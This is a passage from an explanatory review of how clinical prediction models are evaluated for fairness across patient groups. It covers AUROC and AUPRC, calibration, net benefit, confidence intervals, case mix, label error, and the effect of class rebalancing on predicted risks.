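The first line means that AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate, with every patient who has the event counting equally. The second follows from Bayes' rule, which gives precision at threshold t as 1 − P(no event) × FPR(t) / P(score > t). Apart from the event rate, which is the same for every model tested on the same patients, the two lines differ only in that the second divides the false positive rate by P(score > t), the share of all patients who score above the threshold. In the second line, a false positive rate therefore counts 20 times as much at a threshold that 1% of patients exceed as at one that 20% exceed.

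Suppose a model ranks 100 patients by risk of death, and ten of them die. If it ranks a survivor first and a patient who dies second, swapping them raises the AUPRC by 0.05. If it makes the same mistake at ranks 50 and 51, and the patient at 51 is the eighth death, swapping them raises the AUPRC by only 0.0003. Either swap raises the AUROC by 0.0011. Correcting a higher-ranked mistake tends to add more to the AUPRC, and this tendency is very strong near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues state as Theorem 2 that it always adds more, but there are exceptions. If the ranking starts with five survivors, four deaths, a survivor and a death, correcting the lower of the two mistakes adds more.

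Theorem 3 applies this to patient groups. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower event rate. As that group's event rate approaches zero, the probability that the single correction that most improves AUPRC involves only patients from the other group approaches 1. This is because calibrated risks in a low-rate group must be mostly low. If 1% of the group have the event, no more than 2% can have a predicted risk above 50%. The top of the ranking, where corrections raise AUPRC most, therefore fills up with patients from the other group.

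### Experiments on AUPRC and patient groups

McDermott and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated scores for two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, both starting with an AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen measure. In the other, they generated several small random reshufflings of the ranking at each step and kept the one that scored best on that measure, which is closer to how developers choose between imperfect models. Optimizing for AUROC improved both groups about equally. Optimizing for AUPRC mainly improved the group with the higher event rate, and in the reshuffling version the other group's AUROC fell.

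The simulated groups had only 200 patients each in the first version and 100 in the second. At an event rate of 1%, the low-rate group would have had one or two events. Averaging over 20 simulated data sets reduces the noise, but the simulation is better evidence that AUPRC can favour one group than of how much it does so.

The results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained boosted trees on four data sets, covering income, reoffending, law students' bar exam results and deaths in MIMIC intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. They varied the weight of each group to get a range of models, and checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC had an AUROC gap favouring the group with the higher event rate more often than models with a high overall AUROC did. There was no consistent pattern where event rates were similar, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group where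 they differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect rose with the ratio of the event rates (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002).

MIMIC was the only clinical data set, and its event rates were close between groups: 12.5% and 11.9% by sex, and 13.9% and 9.3% by race. The largest ratio between groups in any data set was about 2.8, for income by sex. The simulation used a ratio of five, similar to the gap in recorded suicide rates after outpatient mental health visits, where the rate was nearly five times as high for white patients as for Black patients. None of the experiments covered an outcome as rare as suicide, so for suicide models the case against AUPRC rests on the theory and the simulation.

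AUROC also gives more weight to groups with more events. It counts every misranked pair of patients equally, but a group with few events contributes few of the pairs. In the example, five-sixths of the patients with events are in group A, so the overall AUROC depends mostly on how well the model ranks them.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for screening where missing an event is harmful, and for allocating care between groups. They reserve AUPRC for problems where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They also searched for the source of the belief that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of 424 papers that made the claim, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it.

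### Average loss and calibration

The average loss, which training minimises, is a poor guide to which group is worst served, because log loss depends heavily on the event rate. At Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues found that the groups' losses rose with their event rates, with few exceptions, and were almost unrelated to the order of their AUROCs or calibration errors. A model that gave every patient their group's exact death rate, without distinguishing between patients in the same group, would have a loss of 0.041 for patients aged 18 to 30, of whom 0.69% died, and about four times that, 0.170, for those aged 75 to 90, of whom 4.08% died.

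Pfohl and colleagues therefore tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss in some of their training methods. In the invented example, the adjustment changes which group looks worse off. Before it, group A does, because the group-aware model's loss is 0.236 in A and 0.077 in group B. But the baselines are 0.325 and 0.098, so the model improves on them by 0.089 in A and only 0.021 in B. Neither measure is clearly right, because a group with a low event rate has less loss to remove.

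The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, has the same problem. Shortreed and colleagues report a score of 0.0063 for their best model of suicide attempts after specialty visits, where zero is perfect. Predicting the average risk for every visit would score 0.0065, almost the same. Loss and Brier scores are poor for comparing two groups, though they are useful for comparing two models on the same group.

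Calibration by group detects the error in the group-blind model. A simple check is to divide observed events by predicted events. The ratio is 1.49 in group A, where the model understates risk, and 0.38 in group B, where it overstates risk. Researchers seldom check calibration by group. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) reviewed studies of fairness in medical AI and counted 184 uses of measures that compare performance between groups, but calibration featured in only nine assessments.

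A model could still have a ratio of 1 if it gave everyone in a group the same average risk, which would make it useless for deciding whom to call. It could also overstate high risks and understate low ones so that the errors cancel. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which compares observed event rates with predicted risks across the whole range, because single-number summaries can hide the direction of the errors. For a decision at a 10% threshold, the part of the plot around 10% matters most.

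### Net benefit in each group

Net benefit depends on both ranking and calibration, and it takes account of how much harm each kind of error does. With N patients and a threshold t, the formula is:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, each false alarm offsets 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, of a true positive. In group A, both models flag 80 patients with the event and 180 without it. The net benefit is 80/1,000 − (180/1,000)/9, or 0.060, equivalent to finding 60 events per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. In group B, the group-aware model flags 10 patients with the event and 49 without it, for a net benefit of 0.0046. The group-blind model finds six more events but adds 147 false alarms, which offset about 16 true positives, so its net benefit is lower, at −0.0058.

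A model should have a higher net benefit than both flagging nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody. Flagging everybody can be hard to beat when many patients have the condition. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without it, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women the more extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer.

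Comparing net benefit between groups is less straightforward. It can never exceed the event rate, so group B's could not be higher than 0.020 even with perfect predictions. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, add that a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it leaves far more people to suffer the event in a group where the event is common. They propose a version that puts the event rate back in:

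subgroup net benefit = 1 − event rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ measures how well the treatment works, and they suggest setting it to the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk of the event. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the event, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody is treated. With λ at 0.5, the group-aware model raises group A's score from 0.900 to 0.930 and group B's from 0.980 to 0.982. By this measure, group A is still worse off despite its higher sensitivity, but the model narrows the gap.

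Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, with a model used to refer people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. They set the threshold at 15% and λ at 0.58. With no programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity understated risk in the Asian group, lowering its score by 32 (16 to 49).

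The study also tested what would happen if the programme took 5% of people at random. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 25, but it did so by harming both through false positives. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement, whatever the measure, so each group's own score has to appear beside it.

Subgroup net benefit has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the threshold and λ, and a treatment may work less well in one group than in another. The score also depends on the event rate, so most of a difference between groups can come from their health rather than from the model. These difficulties may be one reason the measure is rare. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies, and only subgroup net benefit measured clinical usefulness. According to *Fairness gaps persist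 in clinical AI metrics*, the published version of the review includes 63 metrics from 42 publications, and still only one measures clinical usefulness.

### Ratios of the best group to the worst

Afrose and colleagues summarise gaps by dividing the highest group value by the lowest. They count a ratio up to 1.25 as fair, following the "80% rule" used to assess disparate impact. The ratio is easy to read but can be badly misleading.

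Whether a ratio shows a gap between groups depends on whether it compares successes or failures. If a model catches 95% of events in one group and 80% in another, the ratio of sensitivities is 1.19, close enough to 1 to pass a ratio-based fairness test. The same model misses 5% of events in one group and 20% in the other, a ratio of 4. Sensitivities of 12% and 10% would also pass, although the model would miss most events in both groups.

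The ratio also becomes very large when the lowest value is near zero. One of the resampling methods that Afrose and colleagues tested had a racial disparity of 316.3 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between flags and outcomes, because the coefficient for Hispanic patients was only 0.001. If that coefficient had been exactly zero, the ratio would have been undefined, and if it had been slightly negative, the ratio would have been negative.

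A developer can also improve a ratio of sensitivities by flagging more people. If the clinic flags everyone, sensitivity is 100% in every group and the ratio is a perfect 1. Something similar happened when Afrose and colleagues predicted lung cancer survival. NearMiss1, a method that discards many of the more common cases, had the lowest disparity in sensitivity between age groups, with values from 0.63 to 1.00, but its precision was as low as 0.03 in one group. Listing each group's sensitivity and precision separately would have made the problem obvious.

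### Which measure answers which question

The choice of measure depends on what the clinic will do with the prediction.

| Clinical question | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Can a patient rely on the risk estimate when choosing a treatment? | Calibration plots, and observed events divided by predicted events |
| Of the patients who will have the event, how many will the clinic reach? | Sensitivity at the clinic's threshold |
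| How often will staff respond to a false alarm? | Precision at the same threshold |
| Do the records distinguish patients who will have the event from others in their group? | AUROC within each group |
| Who gets a place when there are only a few? | Sensitivity and precision at that capacity, and ranking across groups |
| Does acting on the flags do more good than harm? | Net benefit, against flagging nobody and flagging everybody |

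*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends always reporting four things for any model, namely AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event. Reporting all four for each patient group would expose the group-blind model's errors. The plot of predicted risks would also help explain the group-aware model's gap in sensitivity, because it would show that half of group B's events occur among patients whose risk is below 10%.

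## When is a measured gap real?

Every performance measure is an estimate from the patients in the test set. Another sample from the same hospital would give a different value, so a measured gap between groups may be due to chance. It may also come from differences in case mix, meaning the range of patients and risks in each group, or from errors in the recorded outcomes.

### Events and confidence intervals

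Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the event. The number of events in a group therefore limits what anyone can know about sensitivity there, however many patients the group has. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The Wilson interval, which works fairly well in small samples, includes every true sensitivity p for which

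|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p̂ is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of events. If the observed sensitivity is 50%, the interval is:

| Events in the group | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

A simpler formula, the Wald interval, puts p̂ in place of p under the square root. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that the Wald interval is unreliable in small samples and for values near 0 or 1. If a group has one event and the model misses it, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the sensitivity were known exactly. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 79%.

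Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, which takes about 385 events at a sensitivity of 50%. At the death rate of Black patients at Stanford, the test set would need about 19,300 Black patients to include that many deaths, but it has only about 2,050. For suicide deaths after mental health specialty visits, a group would need about 1.7 million visits, even if each were by a different person.

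Older rules of thumb set lower minimums for the number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. They calculate that checking a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients would require 949 patients, 408 of them with the event.

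They also simulated 100 studies of that model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, assuming its predictions were correct. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. The model could therefore look badly miscalibrated in a patient group with 43 events even if its predictions for that group were correct.

The uncertainty in a gap comes from both groups, but most of it usually comes from the smaller one. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% in a group with 1,000 events and 50% in a group with 30. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 28. Adding more events to the larger group would barely narrow the interval.

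If the true gap were 10 points, a study with 30 events in the smaller group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The smaller group would need about 240 events to raise that to four times in five. With 30 events, a measured gap must be at least 18 points to be significant, so a significant result would exaggerate a true gap of 10.

### Precise predictions for each group

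The training data add another source of chance. A model trained on a different sample of patients would give different predictions, most of all in groups with few patients. The method that Riley, Collins and colleagues applied to kidney injury estimates this instability before anyone trains a model. Researchers choose the main predictors, describe how these are distributed among patients, and assume a plausible logistic regression. For a patient with predictor values x, the variance of the predicted risk on the log-odds scale is then

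variance = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

where n is the number of patients in the training data and I is the average information that one patient contributes. Researchers can try different values of n and compare the resulting intervals across groups.

In the kidney injury example with ethnicity as a predictor and 795 patients, the probability that chance in the training data would put a patient on the wrong side of a 10% threshold averaged 19% for Asian patients and 10% for white patients. The average across all patients was 11%, which hides this difference because most of them are white.

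The required sample size depends on the decision as well as the group. For a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes, 453 patients would be enough to estimate the overall risk and limit overfitting. Narrowing the uncertainty interval around every patient's predicted risk to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients, because of one rare combination of predictors found in 1.2% of patients. With a sample of 453, the interval for patients with that combination would run from 28% to 70%. Riley, Collins and colleagues still judge 453 patients adequate, because the whole interval is above the clinical threshold of about 6% and the decision would be the same anywhere in it. If the threshold were 20%, they would want about 1,224 patients.

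The formula is a large-sample approximation. According to *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, it works less well when there are few patients or events. For the smallest groups, researchers should check the result by simulation.

### Repeated visits and copied records

The intervals above assume that each event belongs to a different patient. In data that count visits, one death can follow several visits by the same person, and a model that misses the person at one visit will probably miss them at the next. If each patient with the event has m such visits, a standard approximation is:

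effective number of events = visits followed by the event / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar the model's results are for visits by the same patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The outpatient suicide model's test data had about 30 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide, or about four per person. If ρ is 0.5, these visits provide as much information as 12 independent events, and if ρ is 0.8, about nine. The equivalent number is even lower if a few people account for most of the visits.

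One solution is to use a single visit per patient. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) did this in *MOTOR* when they tested a model that predicts the time until a diagnosis, partly because models can overfit to highly correlated samples from one patient. Another solution is to keep every visit but calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole patients, so that each patient's visits stay together.

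Copied records are an extreme case, where ρ equals 1. If a developer copies each of ten events ten times, software that treats the copies as separate patients will report an interval of 40% to 60% for a sensitivity of 50%. The correct interval is still 24% to 76%. SMOTE's synthetic events are not exact copies, but they are interpolated between the same ten patients and add no information about other patients. Tseng and colleagues raise this concern about a study of 109,490 people at Vanderbilt, where resampling may have reused the few events in minority groups many times.

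Copying patients' records before splitting the data causes a further error, because the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Developers should split first and resample only the training set. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) also warns that synthetic data can conceal or amplify bias if people treat the generated profiles as clinical evidence.

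### Comparing many groups

The more groups researchers compare, the larger the widest gap will be by chance. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities when a model's true sensitivity is 50% in every group.

| Groups compared | 30 events in each | 100 events in each | 300 events in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
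| 5 | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 34 | 19 | 11 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects all the common summaries of gaps they examined, including the ratio of the best group to the worst. For the variance between groups, they derive its exact size:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

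Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured sensitivities gives an estimate of how much true sensitivity varies across groups. With 30 events per group and a sensitivity near 50%, the standard error is about 9 points. If the measured sensitivities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the corrected standard deviation would be only about 4 points.

Ordinary bootstrapping recalculates the summary on random resamples of the data. The resulting intervals don't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues subtract both layers. They tried this on a census data set often used in fairness research, where some groups defined by race and sex have fewer than 50 people. The usual measures showed significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

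Testing many groups for significance also produces false alarms. Six racial and ethnic groups, two sexes and six age bands make 72 intersections. If researchers test each one at the 5% level, they can expect three or four significant gaps even if the model performs equally in all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.07%. But it can also miss real gaps in small groups, because a group with 30 events would then have to differ from the rest by about 31 points, instead of 18, to count as significant. If researchers choose a few groups in advance, for clinical reasons, they need a much smaller correction and miss fewer real gaps. Dropping small groups from the analysis also reduces false alarms, but Lum and colleagues object that it may further marginalise the people in them.

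### Differences in case mix

A gap too large to be explained by chance does not necessarily mean that the model is worse for one group. Suppose two groups both have an event rate of 10%, and every predicted risk is correct. In group C, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 15%. In group D, half have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 19%. The AUROC is 0.64 in C and 0.75 in D, because patients whose risks differ widely are easier to rank.

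Pfohl, Harris and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a gap comes from case mix. They weight every patient in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same record belongs to the group being examined, which gives the weighted population that group's mix of records. They then subtract the model's performance in the weighted population from its performance in the group. Any remaining difference must come from something other than case mix.

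In US census data, the mix of records explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its performance in nearly all groups, which suggests that people with similar records had different probabilities of enrolment depending on their race or ethnicity.

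A remaining difference of zero does not rule out a fault in the model, though. If a model does not use group membership and has learned little about the kinds of patient common in a small group, it will perform equally badly for similar patients in other groups. The whole gap will then appear to come from case mix in the weighted comparison, even though more training data could have reduced it. The method also fails when group membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the records, because the weighted population then consists mostly of the group.

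### The opioid study

Case mix may explain why a model at the University of Michigan unexpectedly had a higher AUROC for Black patients, who were a small minority, than for white patients. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24,040 surgical patients, of whom 1,175 (4.9%) were Black and 21,482 (89%) were white. A logistic regression predicted persistent opioid use, identified from prescriptions filled up to 180 days after discharge. The event rate was 26% for Black patients and 20% for white patients. The AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 for white patients (0.85 to 0.88), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

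The researchers suspected that risk varied more among the Black patients, whose pain scores, for example, were more spread out. To test this, they used gender and the predictors from two opioid models to estimate each patient's probability of being Black. They then matched each Black patient in the test set to the one or two white patients with the closest probabilities, using no white patient more than once. They did not match on the outcome or change the model.

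| White patients in the comparison | AUROC, white patients (95% interval) | AUROC, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.93 |
| One match per Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) | 0.93 |
| Two matches per Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.93 |

Neither matched difference was significant, but matching removed only about a third of the gap with one match per patient and somewhat under half with two. It also discarded most of the white patients, which widened the intervals. With one match, even the original gap of 0.066 would probably not have been significant. Both matched intervals include the original value of 0.86, so the gap could have narrowed partly by chance.

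Ladhania and colleagues repeated the analysis with a boosted-tree model that predicted new persistent use among 11,508 patients who had not recently taken opioids. The AUROC was 0.71 for Black patients (0.59 to 0.82) and 0.59 for white patients (0.55 to 0.62), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.075). Matching again reduced the difference. This is weak replication, because these patients are a subset of the original cohort. Only 62 of the Black patients developed new persistent use, and about 15 of them were in the test set if they were split in the same proportion as all patients.

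The study supports case mix as part of the explanation, but not necessarily the "upstream bias" in its title. That term means bias that enters the data before training, such as through unequal access to care, and matching can show that two groups have different mixes of patients, but not why. Ladhania and colleagues also say they can't rule out label error or unmeasured differences. They recommend a matched analysis alongside any comparison of AUROC between groups, because a group's AUROC may be lower only because its patients have more similar risks. Case mix doesn't explain every gap, though. In a study they cite of kidney injury models, matching did not reduce the difference in performance between the sexes.

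### Label error in the test set

Incorrect outcome labels in the test set can create a gap between groups, hide one or reverse its direction. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in a group have the event, and the model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. The model's true sensitivity in this group is 60%, the same as in other groups, where the labels are correct.

| Outcomes recorded in this group | Recorded events | Flagged among them | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent precision |
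|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| Half the events missing, at random | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 flagged and 30 unflagged events missing | 60 | 50 | 83% | 33% |
| 20 false events added, at random | 120 | 62 | 52% | 41% |

The third row could describe people who seldom see a doctor, because clinicians tend to miss the same events as the model. The group's sensitivity then appears 23 points higher than that of the others. If clinicians instead recorded events that had not happened, it would appear 8 points lower.

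Confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error, so a larger test set would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. To estimate the error, researchers would need to review the charts of a random sample of patients in each group. The sample would have to include patients with neither a flag nor a recorded event, because most of the missing events in the third row are among them.

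### What to report about a gap

For each group, researchers should report the number of events, the number of different patients who had them, and a confidence interval for every measure. Whittle and colleagues note that studies rarely give intervals for measures such as sensitivity and precision. A plot of predicted risks by group would show differences in case mix, and a matched or weighted comparison would estimate how those differences affect the gap. Readers also need to know how many groups the researchers examined, which ones they chose in advance, and how they checked the outcomes.

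The report should also test the difference itself and give its interval. Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is not enough. In the opioid study, the intervals for Black and white patients met at 0.88, but the difference was clearly significant. A non-significant result also doesn't show that performance is equal. The second opioid model's gap was 0.12, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the one measured.

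## Does rebalancing events and non-events improve a clinical model?

Rebalancing inflates a model's predicted risks, so the model flags more patients at a given threshold, but it rarely helps the model rank patients by risk. With logistic regression, lowering the threshold of a model trained on the original data catches about as many events without inflating the predicted risks. Some other types of model rank patients slightly better after rebalancing, but not consistently.

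### How the methods work

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues illustrate the methods with a data set of 100 patients who have the event and 1,900 who don't. There are four common ways to give the two outcomes equal influence on training:

- Random undersampling keeps all 100 events and a random 100 of the non-events. It discards the other 1,800 patients.
- Random oversampling keeps everyone and adds 1,800 copies of patients with the event, drawn at random. Each event then appears 19 times on average.
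- SMOTE also adds 1,800 events, but they are synthetic. For each real event, it finds the most similar other events (usually five) and places new records at random points on the lines between them.
- Class weights leave the data alone and multiply each event's contribution to the loss by 19.

Suppose SMOTE starts from a 70-year-old who died and had a heart rate of 90, and one of the nearest neighbours is an 80-year-old who died and had a heart rate of 110. If the random number is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 73 and has a heart rate of 96. If only the neighbour has diabetes, the synthetic patient gets a value of 0.3 for this yes-or-no predictor, which developers have to round unless they use a version of SMOTE made for mixed data. *Tipping the Balance* also warns that interpolation can produce laboratory values that don't occur together in real patients.

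### Why the predicted risks go up

The effect on predicted risks follows from a short calculation with odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. Take N patients whose records look the same to the model, and suppose that a share q of them have the event. Their odds are Nq / N(1 − q), or q / (1 − q). If every event now appears k times in the training data, the number of events becomes kNq and the number of non-events stays the same, so:

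odds in the rebalanced data = k × q / (1 − q)

Oversampling that repeats each event k times multiplies the odds of an event by k for every kind of patient. Log loss is lowest when the predicted risk for each kind of patient equals the share of events among those patients in the training data, so a model that fits well learns these new odds. All predicted log-odds rise by ln(k), and the ranking of patients doesn't change. A class weight of k has the same effect because it counts each event k times. Undersampling that keeps one in every k non-events also has this effect.

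Balancing data with an event rate of r requires k = (1 − r) / r. The table compares the expected shift with the calibration intercept that van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured in simulations. The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every predicted log-odds, makes the predictions right on average. It is zero for a well-calibrated model and negative when predicted risks are too high.

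| Event rate | k | Expected calibration intercept, −ln(k) | Measured median intercepts | A true risk of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower | 84% |
| 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower | 32% |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower | 11% |

The measured values are close to the expected ones, so the overestimation is a predictable result of changing the event rate. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03.

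The calculation also explains why rebalancing raises sensitivity. A patient whose true risk equals the event rate gets a predicted risk of 50% after balancing. Flagging patients above 50% with the rebalanced model is therefore the same as flagging patients above the event rate with the original model. At an event rate of 1%, this is equivalent to lowering the original model's threshold from 50% to 1%.

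### Tests with logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios by combining the three event rates above with two training set sizes (2,500 or 5,000 patients) and four numbers of predictors (3, 6, 12 or 24). They generated 2,000 training sets for each scenario. They fitted ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, to the original data and to data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They then tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

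In every scenario, the models trained on the original data had a median AUROC at least as high as that of the models trained on rebalanced data. Undersampling often lowered the AUROC, especially when events were rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors. This makes sense because, at an event rate of 1%, undersampling discards about 98% of the patients.

SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, also made predictions too extreme, even with ridge regression. This is likely because a model trained on copies is fitted as if 25 events were thousands of separate ones, so it overfits to chance patterns. Correcting the average risk does not fix the overly extreme predictions.

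In the ovarian tumour data, rebalancing inflated the predicted risks and did not improve discrimination. The models were trained on 2,695 premenopausal women and tested on another 674. The predictors were age, the largest diameter of the tumour and the number of papillary structures (small growths on its inner wall). The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 with the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing, close to the expected value of −1.44.

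Rebalancing greatly reduced net benefit because it inflated the predicted risks. At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, the ridge models trained on rebalanced data had a negative net benefit, so a clinic using them would have done better to refer nobody. In these data k is 4.2, so by the calculation above, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of only about 9%. A clinic that meant to refer women with a risk of at least 30% would also refer many women whose risk was a third of that.

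### Tests with machine learning models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to six algorithms. Four were logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two classes). The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have undersampling built in. They simulated data with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, then trained each algorithm on the original data and on data rebalanced in four ways.

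At event fractions of 20% and 2%, rebalancing made nearly every algorithm overestimate risk. The main exception was a random forest with random oversampling, which stayed well calibrated at 20%. Calibration at 2% was unstable even without rebalancing, but only the models without any correction had calibration intercepts centred on zero.

The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. At an event rate of 2%, every rebalancing method raised the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered it for boosted trees and the two algorithms with built-in undersampling. For logistic regression, undersampling lowered the AUROC and the other methods had no effect. With eight predictors, logistic regression trained on the original data ranked patients better than either algorithm with built-in undersampling. With 16 predictors, those two algorithms had higher AUROCs but often worse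 calibration.

Carriero and colleagues then predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care in MIMIC-III. They trained the models on only 976 patients, 166 of whom died, and tested them on 33,122. Every rebalanced model overestimated risk, including the random forest with oversampling that had done well in the simulations. Resampling lowered the AUROC for every algorithm except support vector machines, whose AUROC rose slightly. The random forest trained on the original data had the highest AUROC.

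*Tipping the Balance* provides the broadest test on real patients, covering ten data sets with 605,842 patients and event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them and change only the balance of the training data. Compared with training on the original data, AUROC typically changed by −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

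Those increases are large for rare events. For undiagnosed diabetes, which had an event rate of 4%, undersampling raised the Brier score of a boosted-tree model from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving everyone a risk of 4% would have scored 0.038, so by this measure the rebalanced model's probabilities were much worse than using no model, although its AUROC was still 0.83.

The results also show that the odds calculation works in only some cases. The table gives the change in calibration intercept for four of the models, calculated from the published values.

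| Model and outcome | Expected change | Undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | −2.08 | −2.17 | −2.13 | −2.10 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −1.74 | −1.62 | −1.38 |
| Boosted trees, undiagnosed diabetes | −3.18 | −3.22 | −3.07 | −1.61 |
| Boosted trees, death within 48 hours in intensive care | −3.03 | −3.11 | −0.86 | −0.31 |

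Undersampling shifted every model by about the expected amount. Oversampling and SMOTE did so for logistic regression, but sometimes shifted the boosted trees much less. A flexible model can fit the copied patients almost individually, giving very high risks to records that closely resemble them and changing its other predictions little. The predictions in the last row became more extreme after oversampling and SMOTE, which fits this explanation.

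Only one model in the study had a clearly higher AUROC after rebalancing. It was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements in the eICU database, and undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

One of the ten comparisons is probably not a fair test. The "original" model of cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, although only about 3% of patients died. Those values are typical of a balanced model, so the original may already have been trained with class weights. Excluding this comparison would, if anything, make rebalancing look worse.

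### When a lower threshold or recalibration gives the same result

If rebalancing only multiplies the predicted odds by k, a developer can flag the same patients and still have correct risks by training on the original data and lowering the threshold. If the rebalanced model's threshold is t, the new threshold's odds should be t / (1 − t) divided by k. Alternatively, the developer can keep the rebalanced model and divide its predicted odds by k. The published version of *Tipping the Balance* concludes that changing the threshold can typically reproduce the gains from rebalancing.

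In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derive a correction of the second kind for random undersampling and oversampling. In simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, the correction generally improved calibration and did not change the AUROC. Rebalancing the data and then reversing the effect therefore helps only if the resulting model ranks patients better than one trained on the original data.

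The correction doesn't work for SMOTE, according to Liu (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Liu trained boosted trees on five public data sets, only one of them clinical, and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted risks and observed rates across ten bands of risk. The error was 0.090 with SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. This method sets aside some real patients to learn the observed event rate for each predicted risk, and it never maps a higher prediction to a lower rate.

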